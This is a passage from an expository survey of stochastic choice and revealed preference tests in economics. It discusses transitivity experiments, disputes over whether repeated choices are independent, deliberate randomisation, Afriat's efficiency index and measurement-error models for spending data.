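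Dean and colleagues used the test on their menus of sums and rejected random utility with a p-value too small to distinguish from zero. They expected the full menu to be responsible, but when they changed the model to let any subject take the default from that menu, they still rejected it (p = 0.005). Subjects also took the default from menus of three more often than their choices from pairs implied, and a model that allowed for this as well was not rejected (p = 0.65). When the researchers repeated the analysis with only half of the subjects, the p-value for the model that made an exception only for the full menu rose from 0.005 to 0.25, so they would have concluded that random utility failed only on that menu.

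They also report that, given the observed frequencies, the model could describe at most 86.6% of the subjects as maximising a fixed ranking. The true share may be much lower.

Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, extended the method to test whether people in couples have the same preferences as single people. Surveys usually record what a couple buys together, but not who wanted what. Hubner therefore imagines replacing a husband and wife with a single man who has his preferences and a single woman who has hers. If preferences do not depend on living in a couple, some mixture of such pairings must reproduce the observed spending of couples, single men and single women. Hubner rejected this hypothesis with Dutch, Russian and Spanish data, so such tests can detect violations in surveys of household spending. The conclusion depends on assumptions about how couples form, such as that people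 choose partners for their characteristics and not their identity.

### Testing one person at a time

The classic attempt to show that individuals violate transitivity is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), whose data Balakrishnan and colleagues reanalysed. Tversky used five gambles in which larger prizes came with lower chances of winning, from $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24 to $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24. He expected people to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, where the chances looked nearly the same, but the better odds between the $4.00 and $5.00 gambles, where the difference in chances was obvious. Together these choices would form a cycle. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed most prone to the pattern, and had each choose 20 times from every pair.

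Most of the eight subjects in Tversky's experiment made choices that violated weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that majority choices contain no cycle. His statistical test found most of these violations significant. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had taken his critical values from a distribution that does not apply when the hypothesis consists of inequalities. With the right distribution, only one subject's violation remained significant.

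A cycle in observed choices can be weak evidence of a cycle in the true probabilities. Suppose a subject chooses gamble a over c in 14 of 20 trials and c over e in 12 of 20, but a over e in only 3 of 20. These majorities form a cycle. But if her true probability of choosing c over e were one half or less, the true probabilities would not form a cycle, and a subject with a probability of exactly one half would choose c at least 12 times in 25% of experiments. Showing that a cycle is real requires good evidence for every link in it.

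In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong condition to test, because a person with transitive but changing rankings can violate it, as in Condorcet's example. They tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain each person's choices, which for five gambles means testing the triangle inequalities. The choice frequencies of the subject in our example also violate one of these inequalities, since 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15 and the limit is 1. But the standard error of this sum is 0.17, so the excess of 0.15 could be due to chance.

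They found that Tversky's data, and data from many of the more than 20 other studies they reconsidered, were consistent with transitive preferences. They then ran a new experiment in which 18 people chose between pairs of gambles from three sets, again 20 times per pair. The mixture model fitted nearly everyone, and it was rejected about as often as a 5% test would reject a true model by chance.

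Twenty choices per pair give little power to test any one person. If the example's frequencies were the subject's true probabilities, a test of that one inequality would detect the violation only about 22% of the time. Testing many people is more informative, because if all 18 subjects had such probabilities, we would expect about four rejections in each set of gambles. So the experiment makes it unlikely that strong intransitivity is common, but it does not show that any particular subject is transitive. The mixture model is also fairly restrictive. If we chose the ten probabilities for five gambles at random, only about 5% of the resulting tables would satisfy it.

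Other researchers have since applied this approach to individuals. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the paper had classified people as intransitive using an index that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants with the mixture model and with weak stochastic transitivity. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* asked each participant to choose 15 times from every pair of five items. It checked the choice percentages against the triangle inequalities and, when they failed, used statistical software designed for such conditions.

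A raw count of cycles remains a common measure. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* proposes an "intransitivity ratio" as a check on the quality of a ranking. Such a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often cycles arise by chance. If a person likes three options equally, so that luck determines the majority choice from each pair, those choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

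### Allowing people to differ

When each subject answers a question only once, researchers usually pool the subjects and treat the shares as one person's probabilities. Differences between people can then look like irrationality. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Shuhua Si studies strong stochastic transitivity, which holds for logit and similar models. Under this condition, if people mostly choose x over y and y over z, they choose x over z at least as often as they make either of those choices.

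Si reanalysed an experiment by John Clithero in which 31 people chose once from each pair of 17 snacks. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires them to choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks more than 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. Of the 680 possible groups of three snacks, 41.8% violated this condition. One explanation is that some snacks are hard to compare, which makes choices between them noisier. Sampling error contributes too. If 31 people chose between each pair of three snacks by tossing a coin, the shares would violate the condition about three-quarters of the time.

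Si then tested whether a mixture of people who each satisfy strong stochastic transitivity could have produced the shares, and found that it could for every group of three, four or five snacks. Perhaps half the subjects prefer fruit and half prefer chocolate, and most of both groups prefer KitKat to M&M's. A separate task in the same experiment supports this. It asked each subject ten times whether she preferred a given snack to a reference candy. Nine subjects always preferred Fruit Snacks to the candy and never preferred M&M's to it, while six did the reverse.

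Allowing people to differ makes a model more flexible, so it will fit more data whether or not it is true. With three options, two-thirds of all possible tables of pairwise shares fit the mixture model, so passing the test means little. With five options, only 4.8% fit, yet all 6,188 groups of five snacks passed. A rival model treats the population as one person but lets some pairs be harder to compare than others. With five options, 11.7% of possible tables fit this model, but 26.4% of the groups of five snacks violated it. The snack data therefore favour differences in taste quite strongly.

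Si developed a test of whether choice shares fall outside the mixture model. Like Kitamura and Stoye's test, it compares the shares' distance from the model with the distance sampling error would produce. It allows any degree of correlation among a subject's repeated answers. In a simulation, 100 people each answered ten questions about three options, and each of the three choice probabilities lay 0.04 beyond the model's boundary. The test detected this 76% of the time when people answered independently and 59% of the time when they always repeated their first answer.

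Si applied it to judgements about which of two distorted images looked more like an original, with 40 responses per pair. About 30% of the groups of three images violated strong stochastic transitivity, and 0.1% violated the mixture model. Si used half of the responses to find violations of the mixture model and the other half to test them, so that no violation was tested on the data that had suggested it. The test rejected the model for one group of three images, 13 groups of four and 66 groups of five, out of 174,720 possible groups of five. Many of these groups overlap, so the 66 rejections are not independent evidence.

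### Tests that do not need large samples

Most of these tests have the intended error rate only in large samples. *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a test whose error rate is at most 5% at any sample size, even for models that do not predict a unique probability for each choice. In its simplest form, the analyst splits the data in half and uses one half to estimate an unrestricted model. On the other half, she calculates the ratio of the choices' probability under that model to their probability under the best-fitting model that satisfies the hypothesis. She rejects the hypothesis only if this ratio is above 20. If the hypothesis is true, the ratio is at most 1 on average, so it exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time. The test will usually have less power than one that uses all the data and a more exact critical value.

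*How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) instead uses simulation to test whether a single subject's choices between gambles could have come from a noisy version of utility maximisation. It simulates many sets of choices from the noisy model, on the same menus the subject faced, and checks whether the real choices look unusual among them. If the analyst knew the subject's utility function and level of noise, the test's error rate would never exceed the intended one, even for a short record. In practice she has to estimate both from the same choices, so the error rate is only approximately the intended one. The test also assumes that the subject's choices are independent of one another given the menus.

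## Whether one person has stable choice probabilities

Tests of one person's transitivity treat her 20 answers to a question as independent draws with a fixed probability. If that probability keeps drifting and never settles, her sample frequency has no fixed value to approach, and ρ does not describe her choices.

### Asking again after minutes or days

In an experiment John Hey and Chris Orme reported in 1994, 80 people answered 100 questions about pairs of gambles and answered the same questions again some days later. About a quarter of the answers changed. In a 1997 study, Parker Ballinger and Nathaniel Wilcox repeated questions within a single session, and a typical subject changed about a fifth of her answers.

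If a person chooses a gamble with fixed probability p and her answers are independent, she reverses herself with probability 2p(1 − p). A reversal rate of one quarter would therefore fit someone who takes her favourite about 85% of the time on every question, someone who tosses a coin on half the questions and has firm preferences on the rest, or someone a quarter of whose preferences changed for good between the sessions. Only the last of these has no fixed probabilities, but we cannot distinguish her from the others with two answers per question.

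### The dispute over independence

We can learn more from 20 answers per question, which Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober collected when they tested 18 subjects for transitivity. Each subject made 800 choices in one session. To keep subjects from remembering earlier answers, the experimenters rotated among three sets of gambles and a set of distractors, so a question came back at least 24 questions later.

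The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that frequencies can hide what such a person is doing. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee on 60% of days, and reverses all three preferences on the other days. Her preferences form a cycle every day. Yet over many days each of the three frequencies is 60%, below the two-thirds limit that random utility sets for such a cycle. An analyst who looks only at the frequencies would conclude that a mixture of consistent rankings explains her choices. If her answers were independent, the frequencies would contain all the information in the data, but here the analyst can see the cycle only by comparing answers from the same day.

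Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, looked for shifting preferences in the 18 subjects' data. For the gambles that copied Tversky's, he compared each of a subject's 20 rounds of ten questions with every other round and counted the answers that differed. If the answers are independent draws from fixed probabilities, these counts should vary only by chance. If a subject's preferences shift during the session, some pairs of rounds will differ much more than others, and rounds far apart will usually differ more than neighbouring ones. He shuffled each subject's answers to each question among the rounds 100,000 times to see how much variation chance produces. Shuffling leaves the frequencies unchanged but removes any pattern over time.

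Eight of the 18 subjects failed at least one of his two tests at the 5% level, when about two would be expected to by chance. For 15 of the 18, the distance between two rounds correlated positively with how much they differed. One subject's first few rounds were so unlike her later ones that none of the shuffles produced as much variation.

Regenwetter's group replied the next year in *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013). They used another test, which counts how often a subject's answer to a question changes from one presentation to the next. It rejected independence in only about 3% of 540 cases, fewer than chance would produce. In simulations with independent answers, the error rate of Birnbaum's tests depended on the underlying choice probabilities. When they ran his tests on all three sets of gambles, no subject failed on all three. They argued that because the sets were interleaved,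 it makes little sense to say that a person's answers were independent on one set and dependent on another.

Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, replied using the same results. Of the 108 tests the group had run with his method, 29 were significant, compared with the five or six expected by chance. Across the three sets, 42 of the 54 correlations between distance and disagreement were positive.

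Birnbaum has the stronger argument in this exchange. In the group's own simulations, his tests wrongly rejected independence between 4.2% and 6.4% of the time at the 5% level, and even the highest rate would produce only about seven false rejections in 108 tests. With 20 answers per question, a subject whose preferences drift could easily pass the tests on one set of gambles.

The group's preferred test has little power against slow drift. Suppose a person takes a gamble with probability 0.3 in the first ten presentations and 0.7 in the last ten. On average she changes her answer 8.1 times, compared with 9.5 times for someone who always takes it with probability one half, and the number typically varies by about two from chance. The test also examines each question separately, so it cannot detect whether answers to different questions shift together. Cha and colleagues offer a second interpretation,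 that the violations are real but small, and the data from these 18 people do not rule it out. When they dropped each subject's first four answers to every question, the mixture of rankings still fitted nearly everyone.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments by Birnbaum and Jeffrey Bahra, in which 136 participants answered blocks of questions separated by other tasks. Eighteen of them reversed all 20 of their answers in a set of questions between one block and another. If each person's answers were independent and had fixed probabilities, two answers to the same question would differ at most half the time, so the chance of a complete reversal between a given pair of blocks would be less than one in a million. These people evidently changed their minds between blocks.

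### What drifting preferences do to a frequency

Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, model a person whose preferences tend to persist from one session to the next but sometimes shift, and who also makes random errors. She can still hold each set of preferences for a fixed share of the time, so a long-run choice frequency may exist even though her answers are not independent.

The long-run frequency may take a very long time to appear, however. Suppose someone's preference between coffee and tea has a 10% chance of switching each day. Her frequency of choosing coffee approaches one half, but 20 daily choices are only about as informative as three independent ones. The long-run frequency also predicts tomorrow's choice badly, since she will repeat today's with probability 0.9.

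### Repeats that subjects knew about

In most repeated-choice experiments, the subjects do not know that a question will come back. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, told their subjects that questions would be repeated. The 80 subjects, undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between pairs of gambles that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. One gamble was clearly better in some pairs, but not in the four "hard" pairs. In one hard pair, the first gamble paid $1.90 on three faces and $3.85 on the fourth, and the second paid $0.80 on two faces and $4.70 on the other two.

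In the first part, the experimenters repeated the questions at long intervals without warning. In a later part, they asked each question three times in a row, and the subjects knew this in advance. The experimenters paid for one choice picked at random from all these rounds, so subjects could not build a portfolio of gambles by varying their answers.

When subjects weren't told that questions would repeat, 90% changed their answer to at least one. When they were told, 71% still did. Almost all the changes were on hard pairs. A person's mood or information should not change much in the few seconds between repeats, and someone who has just made a mistake has no new reason to make a different one. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most subjects varied their answers on purpose. In a questionnaire, 79% of those who had changed answers said they did so deliberately, typically mentioning hedging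 or diversification.

The conclusion depends on utility not changing between consecutive questions. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model with a new shock for every question would fit the repeated answers. Such a model does not as easily explain another result. On one of the unannounced presentations, subjects could pay five cents to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. For anyone who maximises expected utility, whatever her utility function at the time, a coin toss between two gambles is worth the average of the two. Since that is never more than the better gamble is worth, she would not pay for the toss.

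Deliberate variation also breaks independence, but in the opposite direction from drift. A person who wants an even mixture and knows she will answer three times can always split her answers two to one, whereas three independent tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. Balancing her answers brings their frequencies closer to her intended mixture than independent sampling would.

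It is less clear whether the unannounced changes have the same source. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated the experiment with 49 students at the University of Southern California and recorded the path of the computer mouse towards the chosen gamble. A path that bends towards the other gamble suggests that the person was torn.

| | Agranov and Ortoleva | Adamo and Coricelli |
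|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 80 | 49 |
| Changed an answer, repeats far apart | 90% | 84% |
| Changed an answer, repeats in a row | 71% | 65% |
| Changed an answer when one gamble was better on every measure, repeats far apart | 6% | 24% |

When the repeats came in a row, the mouse paths bent on the first answer and were much straighter on the next two, as if subjects were carrying out a plan. When the repeats were far apart, the paths bent as much the third time as the first. Adamo and Coricelli interpret this as a sign that people gradually balance their answers, but a person who decided afresh each time could produce the same paths. The 24% who sometimes took a plainly worse gamble when repeats were far apart, but never when they were in a row, look more like people making mistakes.

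If both kinds of change came from the same wish to mix, a person who varied her answers to a hard question in one part should usually have varied them in the other. She was 14 percentage points more likely to do so in the original experiment (standard error 6) and 5 points more likely in the replication (standard error 8). The estimates are compatible with each other. Both are small, partly because three answers are a poor measure of a wish to mix. Someone who takes one gamble 80% of the time, independently each time, gives three identical answers in about half of all cases.

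### A model of deliberate randomisation

If a person wants a mixture, defenders of exact data have an argument that does not depend on long runs of choices. She is choosing the mixture itself, so an experimenter can let her pick it directly, say a 60% chance of one gamble and a 40% chance of the other, and observe ρ for that menu with no sampling error.

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella have developed a model of such a person, whom they call cautious. She is unsure which utility function to use, so she has a set of them. For each function v and gamble p she works out the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that v ranks equal to the gamble. She then values the gamble at the lowest of these amounts:

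V(p) = min over v of v⁻¹(E_p[v]),

where E_p[v] is the gamble's expected utility under v. Faced with a menu, she considers every mixture of the options and picks the one with the highest V.

Suppose she has two utility functions. Gamble p is worth $8 under the first and $12 under the second, while gamble q is worth $12 under the first and $8 under the second. Either gamble alone is then worth only $8 to her. Under each function, a coin toss between them has an expected utility halfway between those of p and q, so the toss is worth more than $8 under both and she prefers it. Entropy-cost models also let a person choose her own probabilities, but this model explains her choice of probabilities by hedging between utility functions.

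An experimenter can check one consequence of the formula, that a cautious person never strictly prefers mixing a gamble with a sure amount to taking the better of the two. If q is a sure $10, it is worth $10 under every utility function. Under the function that values p lowest, any mixture of p and q is therefore worth between V(p) and $10, and her own valuation of the mixture cannot be higher than that function's. She will also never mix a gamble with one that every utility function ranks lower.

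### Letting people choose the mixture

Experimenters have found that people mix when given the chance, even where the cautious model implies they should not. Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker found that between 15% and 53% of their subjects let a lottery choose among the available options when they could have picked one themselves. They also studied applications to German universities, where students submitted several rankings at once and only one counted. A significant fraction gave inconsistent rankings although they had no strategic reason to.

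Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, gave subjects a list of questions in which one option stayed the same and the other improved from row to row. In each row a subject could choose either option or randomise between them. Most subjects randomised in most of the questions, over a very large range of values. Someone who randomised only when indifferent would do so in at most one row.

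In a third design, a subject answers the same question 20 times on one screen, and one of the answers counts. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen used this design in *Stable Randomization* with 84 people at Ohio State University, in four settings. In one, subjects chose between a bet that paid $25 with a probability above one half, and otherwise $5, and a second bet with those two chances swapped. In another, they chose between the better bet and a sure $15. The other two were simple games, one against opponents whose past play the subjects knew and one against other people in the room. A subject counted as mixing in a setting if, on at least one question, fewer than 18 of her 20 answers were the same.

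Of the 84 subjects, 52% mixed in all four settings and 17% in none. Those who mixed gave the better bet an average of 11.6 of their 20 answers when it won 55% of the time, and 15.5 when it won 80% of the time. A second group of 84 people, who knew that a single draw would settle all 20 answers, mixed just as much. This suggests that people weren't mixing because they thought one bet was due to win after the other had won a few times.

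So the tendency to randomise appears to be a fairly stable trait, but the reasons for it are less clear. The cautious model rules out mixing the better bet with the worse one, or mixing a bet with a sure $15 except in a tie, yet at least about two-thirds of subjects mixed in every setting. Agranov and colleagues conclude that most models based on preferences cannot explain their results.

An experimenter does not need to estimate any frequencies to test whether preferences like those in the cautious model could explain observed choices. Such preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two options is never worse than the less preferred of them. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) gives a test that takes a finite list of choices and checks whether some convex preference fits all of them. The test treats a chosen mixture as an ordinary choice, as the defence of exact data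 requires.

### Do chosen mixtures match repeated choices?

The defence works only if the mixture a person chooses when asked for one matches her choice probabilities when nobody mentions mixing. The two differ for choices between a better and a worse bet. Agranov and colleagues had 93 new subjects make the 20 choices one at a time and learn after each whether it was the one that counted. The share who mixed the better bet with the worse one fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40%, and stayed there when the subjects went back to answering all 20 at once. When asked the question only once, they almost always took the better bet.

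An experimenter who treated the 20 answers as exact data would have recorded a probability of about 0.78 for the better bet among subjects who mixed when that bet won 80% of the time. But the probability of choosing it in a single choice was close to 1. The recorded mixture would have measured, without sampling error, how people fill in a screen of 20 questions, and it would have made the subjects look willing to give up about $2.70 in expected winnings.

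The evidence for stable choice probabilities is stronger when neither option is clearly better. People did not mix less between the bet and the sure $15 when they chose one at a time. Paul Feldman and John Rehbeck let subjects pick any mixture along a line between gambles, and also gave them repeated choices. According to Adamo and Coricelli, subjects' taste for mixtures in the first task predicted how their answers were spread in the second. In Agranov and Ortoleva's first experiment, a subject who paid for the coin on a question was 23 percentage points more likely than others to change her answer when the question was repeated without notice, and 27 points more likely when it was repeated in a row. In the replication, the figures were 14 and 11 points.

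These results show that people who like mixtures also tend to vary their choices. The defence also requires that a person who chooses a 60–40 mixture take the first gamble in about 60% of her unaided choices. The coin cannot test this because it offers only an even split, and most of those who varied their answers never bought it. They may have preferred to mix for free by varying their own answers.

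A direct test would have to record the proportions each person chooses and how often she later picks each gamble in the same pairs, with enough repeats to tell 60% from 50%. If her choices are independent, detecting that difference 80% of the time takes nearly 200 repeats of a question. The experimenter would also have to ask for the proportions more than once. If a person assigns 12 of her 20 answers to the first gamble today and 9 tomorrow, each reported proportion is one draw from a distribution that the analyst has to estimate from a finite sample.

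## Noise in revealed preference tests of spending data

Economists also test the purchases of individual shoppers. They record the prices a shopper faced and the quantities she bought on several occasions, and check whether a single set of preferences could explain every purchase. The classical test involves no choice probabilities. It assumes that the record is exact and that the shopper bought exactly what she wanted. These assumptions are the deterministic counterpart of assuming that choice frequencies are exact.

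### The generalised axiom and Afriat's theorem

When a shopper buys a bundle, she reveals that she likes it at least as much as any other bundle she could have afforded. She also reveals that she likes it strictly more than any bundle that would have cost less, because she could have bought the cheaper bundle and had money left for a little more.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a contradiction. Suppose a shopper has $6 a week and always buys 3 kilos of one food.

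| Week | Price of apples | Price of bread | Price of cheese | She buys 3 kilos of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | Apples |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | Bread |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | Cheese |

In week 1 she could have bought the bread for $3, so she prefers the apples to the bread. In the same way, week 2 shows that she prefers the bread to the cheese, and week 3 that she prefers the cheese to the apples. No two of these purchases conflict, but the three together form a cycle.

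The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such cycles. Suppose a chain of purchases leads from bundle x to bundle y, and the shopper could have afforded the next bundle in the chain each time she bought one. The axiom then requires that she never bought y when x would have cost less.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies this condition exactly when some increasing, continuous utility function explains every purchase in it. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a version of the theorem that uses two numbers for each purchase t, a utility level φ(t) and a positive value λ(t) of an extra dollar. The record satisfies the axiom if and only if we can find numbers such that, for all purchases s and t,

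φ(s) ≤ φ(t) + λ(t) × [cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t].

Given such numbers, we can build the utility function. For each purchase t, we multiply λ(t) by how much more a bundle x would have cost at prices t than the bundle bought, then add φ(t). U(x) is the smallest of these values. The inequalities guarantee that U gives the bundle from purchase t a utility of exactly φ(t). Any bundle that cost no more at prices t has a utility of at most φ(t), so the shopper could not have done better.

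Revealed preference tests need no formula for utility. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to test spending data, recover preferences from them and forecast demand without such a formula.

### A violation worth twenty cents

Suppose apples cost $1 a kilo and bread $2 in week 1, and the prices are the other way round in week 2. A shopper spends $10 each week. She buys 3.2 kilos of apples and 3.4 of bread in week 1, then 3.4 of apples and 3.2 of bread in week 2. Each bundle would have cost $9.80 in the other week, so each purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle she bought. Afriat's inequalities become

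φ(2) ≤ φ(1) − 0.2λ(1) and φ(1) ≤ φ(2) − 0.2λ(2).

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.2 × [λ(1) + λ(2)], which is impossible because both λs are positive. She fails the test, just as she would if she had spent all her money on the more expensive food each week.

A small recording error could have caused this inconsistency. If she really bought slightly more than 3.33 kilos of apples and slightly less than 3.33 of bread in week 1, her purchases are consistent. The record would then understate her apples by about 4% and overstate her bread by about 2%.

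Real spending records contain errors. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2017) cites a comparison of the purchases that American households scanned at home with a retailer's records. The quantities matched in about 90% of cases, but the prices matched in only about half. In household surveys, analysts often calculate quantities by dividing reported spending by a price index, so errors in either one affect the calculated quantities.

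### Afriat's efficiency index

In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly a record fails. The analyst picks a fraction e and counts another bundle as affordable only if it would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The efficiency index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the two-week example it is 0.98, because at that value the other bundle costs exactly the reduced budget of $9.80, so it is no longer strictly cheaper. For the cycle of apples, bread and cheese, the index is 0.5.

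Polisson and Quah explain that an index of 0.95 means some utility function makes each bundle the shopper bought at least as good as any bundle more than 5% cheaper. It also means that under any well-behaved utility function, she could have reached the same utility for almost 5% less on at least one purchase. According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), one reason to describe inconsistency in terms of money is that the analyst can observe costs but not changes in preference.

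Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, defended this way of measuring failure. He argued that nobody maximises utility exactly, so a statistical test with enough data will always reject exact maximisation, and that researchers should instead ask whether the departure is large enough to be economically important. He suggested a margin of 5%, the "magic number" of significance tests. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian (1990) measured the violations of 38 consumers and found their choices very close to optimal.

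The index contains no model of how errors arise, so an analyst cannot tell how often noise alone would push a consistent shopper below 0.95. A 5% margin therefore does not mean that the test wrongly rejects 5% of consistent shoppers. A lower cut-off allows for more noise, but it also lets more real inconsistency pass. To see how much, suppose that people pick a point at random on each of the two budget lines in the example, as Im and Rehbeck's random shoppers do.

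| Lowest index that passes | Random shoppers who fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 4% |
| 0.5 | None |

With a cut-off of 0.5, nobody can fail, since every $10 bundle costs at least $5 at the other week's prices.

The index is also a doubtful way to rank people. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to the common claim that a person with an index of 0.8 wastes 20% of her income. In his example, someone with an index of 0.8 spends $1 on each of two occasions. She could have bought the same two bundles for $1.30 in total, a saving of 35%, by buying each at the prices she faced when she bought the other. He recommends Polisson and Quah's more careful wording.

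In another of his examples, one shopper acts on the same tastes in nine periods out of ten and on very different tastes in the other. A second shopper switches between the same two sets of tastes every period. Both have an index of 0.8, although the first is much more consistent. The index depends only on how much the budgets must shrink to remove all the contradictions, not on how many there are.

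*Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data* (Dembo 2019) finds a similar problem when the contradictions come from random errors. As the record grows, the index approaches a value that depends on which errors are possible, not on how common they are. If two people can make the same mistakes, but one makes them 1% of the time and the other 20%, their indices approach the same value.

### Varian's smallest adjustment

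In 1985 Varian proposed a test that does include a model of the errors. The analyst finds the smallest change to the recorded quantities that would make them consistent, then asks whether recording errors could plausibly be that large.

In the two-week example, we can subtract 0.02 kilos of apples and 0.04 kilos of bread from the week 1 bundle and add the same amounts to the week 2 bundle. Both bundles then cost $9.90 at week 1 prices, and making these changes slightly larger removes the contradiction. The squares of the four changes sum to 0.004, and no smaller sum would be enough.

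If the shopper's true purchases are consistent, undoing the actual errors would restore consistency, so the smallest adjustment that restores it cannot be larger than the actual errors. Suppose the errors in the four quantities are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The sum of their squares then exceeds 9.49σ² only 5% of the time. The sum of squares for the smallest adjustment is 0.004, so we can reject consistency at the 5% level if 0.004 is more than 9.49σ², which means that σ is below about 0.02 kilos, or about 0.6% of each quantity. An analyst who thinks the records are less accurate than that has no grounds for rejecting consistency.

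The test result depends on σ, which cannot be determined from the shopper's record. The worst possible contradiction on these budgets is to buy only bread in week 1 and only apples in week 2. The smallest adjustments that remove it have squares that sum to 2.78, so if the analyst assumes a σ above 0.54 kilos, the shopper passes whatever she buys.

Aguiar and Kashaev point out that the test requires errors that are normal, have a known variance and add to the true quantities. *A Simple Method to Account for Measurement Errors in Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2013) generalised such procedures and made them fast enough for large data sets, but Aguiar and Kashaev say the analyst must still know how the errors are distributed.

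### Errors that average out

Aguiar and Kashaev wanted a test that does not require this knowledge. They make no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or about whether errors in different goods are related. But without some restriction, there are always errors that would explain the data, however inconsistent the shoppers look, so they assume that the errors cancel out on average across people. They then test whether some distribution of true purchases satisfies this condition while making every person consistent.

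An imagined experiment with our two budgets illustrates how much this allows. Suppose subjects must spend the full $10, and every subject is recorded as buying 1.7 kilos of apples in week 1 and 1.7 kilos of bread in week 2, spending the rest each week on the more expensive food. Each subject has an efficiency index of about 0.76, but the group as a whole passes, because half of them could have intended to buy 3.4 kilos of apples in week 1 and no bread in week 2, and the other half no apples in week 1 and 3.4 kilos of bread in week 2. Both sets of intended purchases are consistent, and together they average to the recorded amounts.

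The group fails only if the two averages add up to less than about 3.33 kilos, as they would if everyone took 1 kilo each time. The condition limits the average error but not any one person's error. The analyst also needs data on many people, and a pass does not show which people are consistent.

Aguiar and Kashaev applied the test to a Spanish survey that recorded each household's spending on 17 categories of goods for four consecutive quarters between 1985 and 1997. They tested exponential discounting, which requires a household to have a stable utility function and to value each later quarter at a constant fraction of the one before. This theory is stricter than the generalised axiom.

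The test assumes that households reported their total spending correctly on average, which allows people to overreport some goods if they underreport others. Comparisons of surveys with official registers in Denmark and Sweden support this assumption. No such comparison exists for spending in the Spanish survey.

| | Single people | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 185 | 2,004 |
| Rejected by a test that ignores errors | 84.3% | 89.8% |
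| Test statistic allowing for errors (critical value 9.49) | 6.5 | 71.0 |
| p-value | 0.17 | Below 10⁻¹² |

The test that ignores errors is too strict. When Aguiar and Kashaev simulated households that all followed the theory but reported their spending with error, the test rejected 79.4% of them.

They conclude that exponential discounting survives for single people but not for couples, perhaps because combining two people's consistent plans can produce an inconsistent one. But the difference may come from the sample sizes. The test statistic is the number of households multiplied by a measure of how far their data depart from the theory. If 185 couples departed from it as much as the 2,004 couples did, their statistic would be about 6.6, almost the same as for single people. The data are strong evidence against exponential discounting for couples, but they do not show that single people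 behave differently.

The conclusion also depends on whether total spending or the reported quantities are assumed to be correct on average. Aguiar and Kashaev strongly rejected exponential discounting when they assumed that the quantities were correct on average.

Their other application used an experiment in which 154 subjects each divided a budget among three assets 50 times by choosing a point on a graph. Only 13% satisfied the generalised axiom exactly. Aguiar and Kashaev tested two explanations, both involving errors in decisions rather than in recording. If subjects' hands slipped when choosing a point, with the slips averaging zero, the test statistic is 299, well above the critical value of about 180, so the test rejects slips alone as an explanation. If subjects instead misread the prices, with the misreadings averaging zero, the statistic is only 18 and the test does not reject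 utility maximisation.

Aguiar and Kashaev take this as evidence that misreading prices is the main source of error. But the statistic is so far below the critical value that the assumption may be flexible enough to explain almost any choices on these budgets. The evidence for the assumption is also indirect. It comes from a separate experiment in which 25 people tried to locate given points on a budget line. Their errors were centred on the right answer, but the experiment did not measure how they perceived prices.

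### Errors in choices from any menu

Varian's smallest adjustment makes sense for quantities of food, but not for a choice between a job in Paris and one in Rome. Dembo's method works for both. It assumes that the person has consistent preferences and that each recorded choice is a mistake with probability π, independently of the others, where π is below one half.

The method looks for pairs of choices that contradict each other. True choices never contradict each other, so every such pair contains at least one mistake. The analyst removes the choice involved in the most contradictions, counts again, and repeats until no contradictory pairs remain. In simulations with 200 choices and a mistake rate π of 30%, about 90% of the removed choices were mistakes, but the method found only 63% of the mistakes. With 25 choices, these figures fell to 74% and 28%. Some mistakes contradict nothing, so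 the share of choices removed tends to understate π. To correct for this, the analyst must assume a distribution for the mistakes.

Dembo applied the method to 47 subjects who had chosen between risky assets in a laboratory. The middle half had estimated error rates between 5% and 14.5%. The method assumes that subjects' true preferences are rational, so these rates are not evidence that they are. Someone whose true preferences formed a cycle would only appear to make more mistakes.

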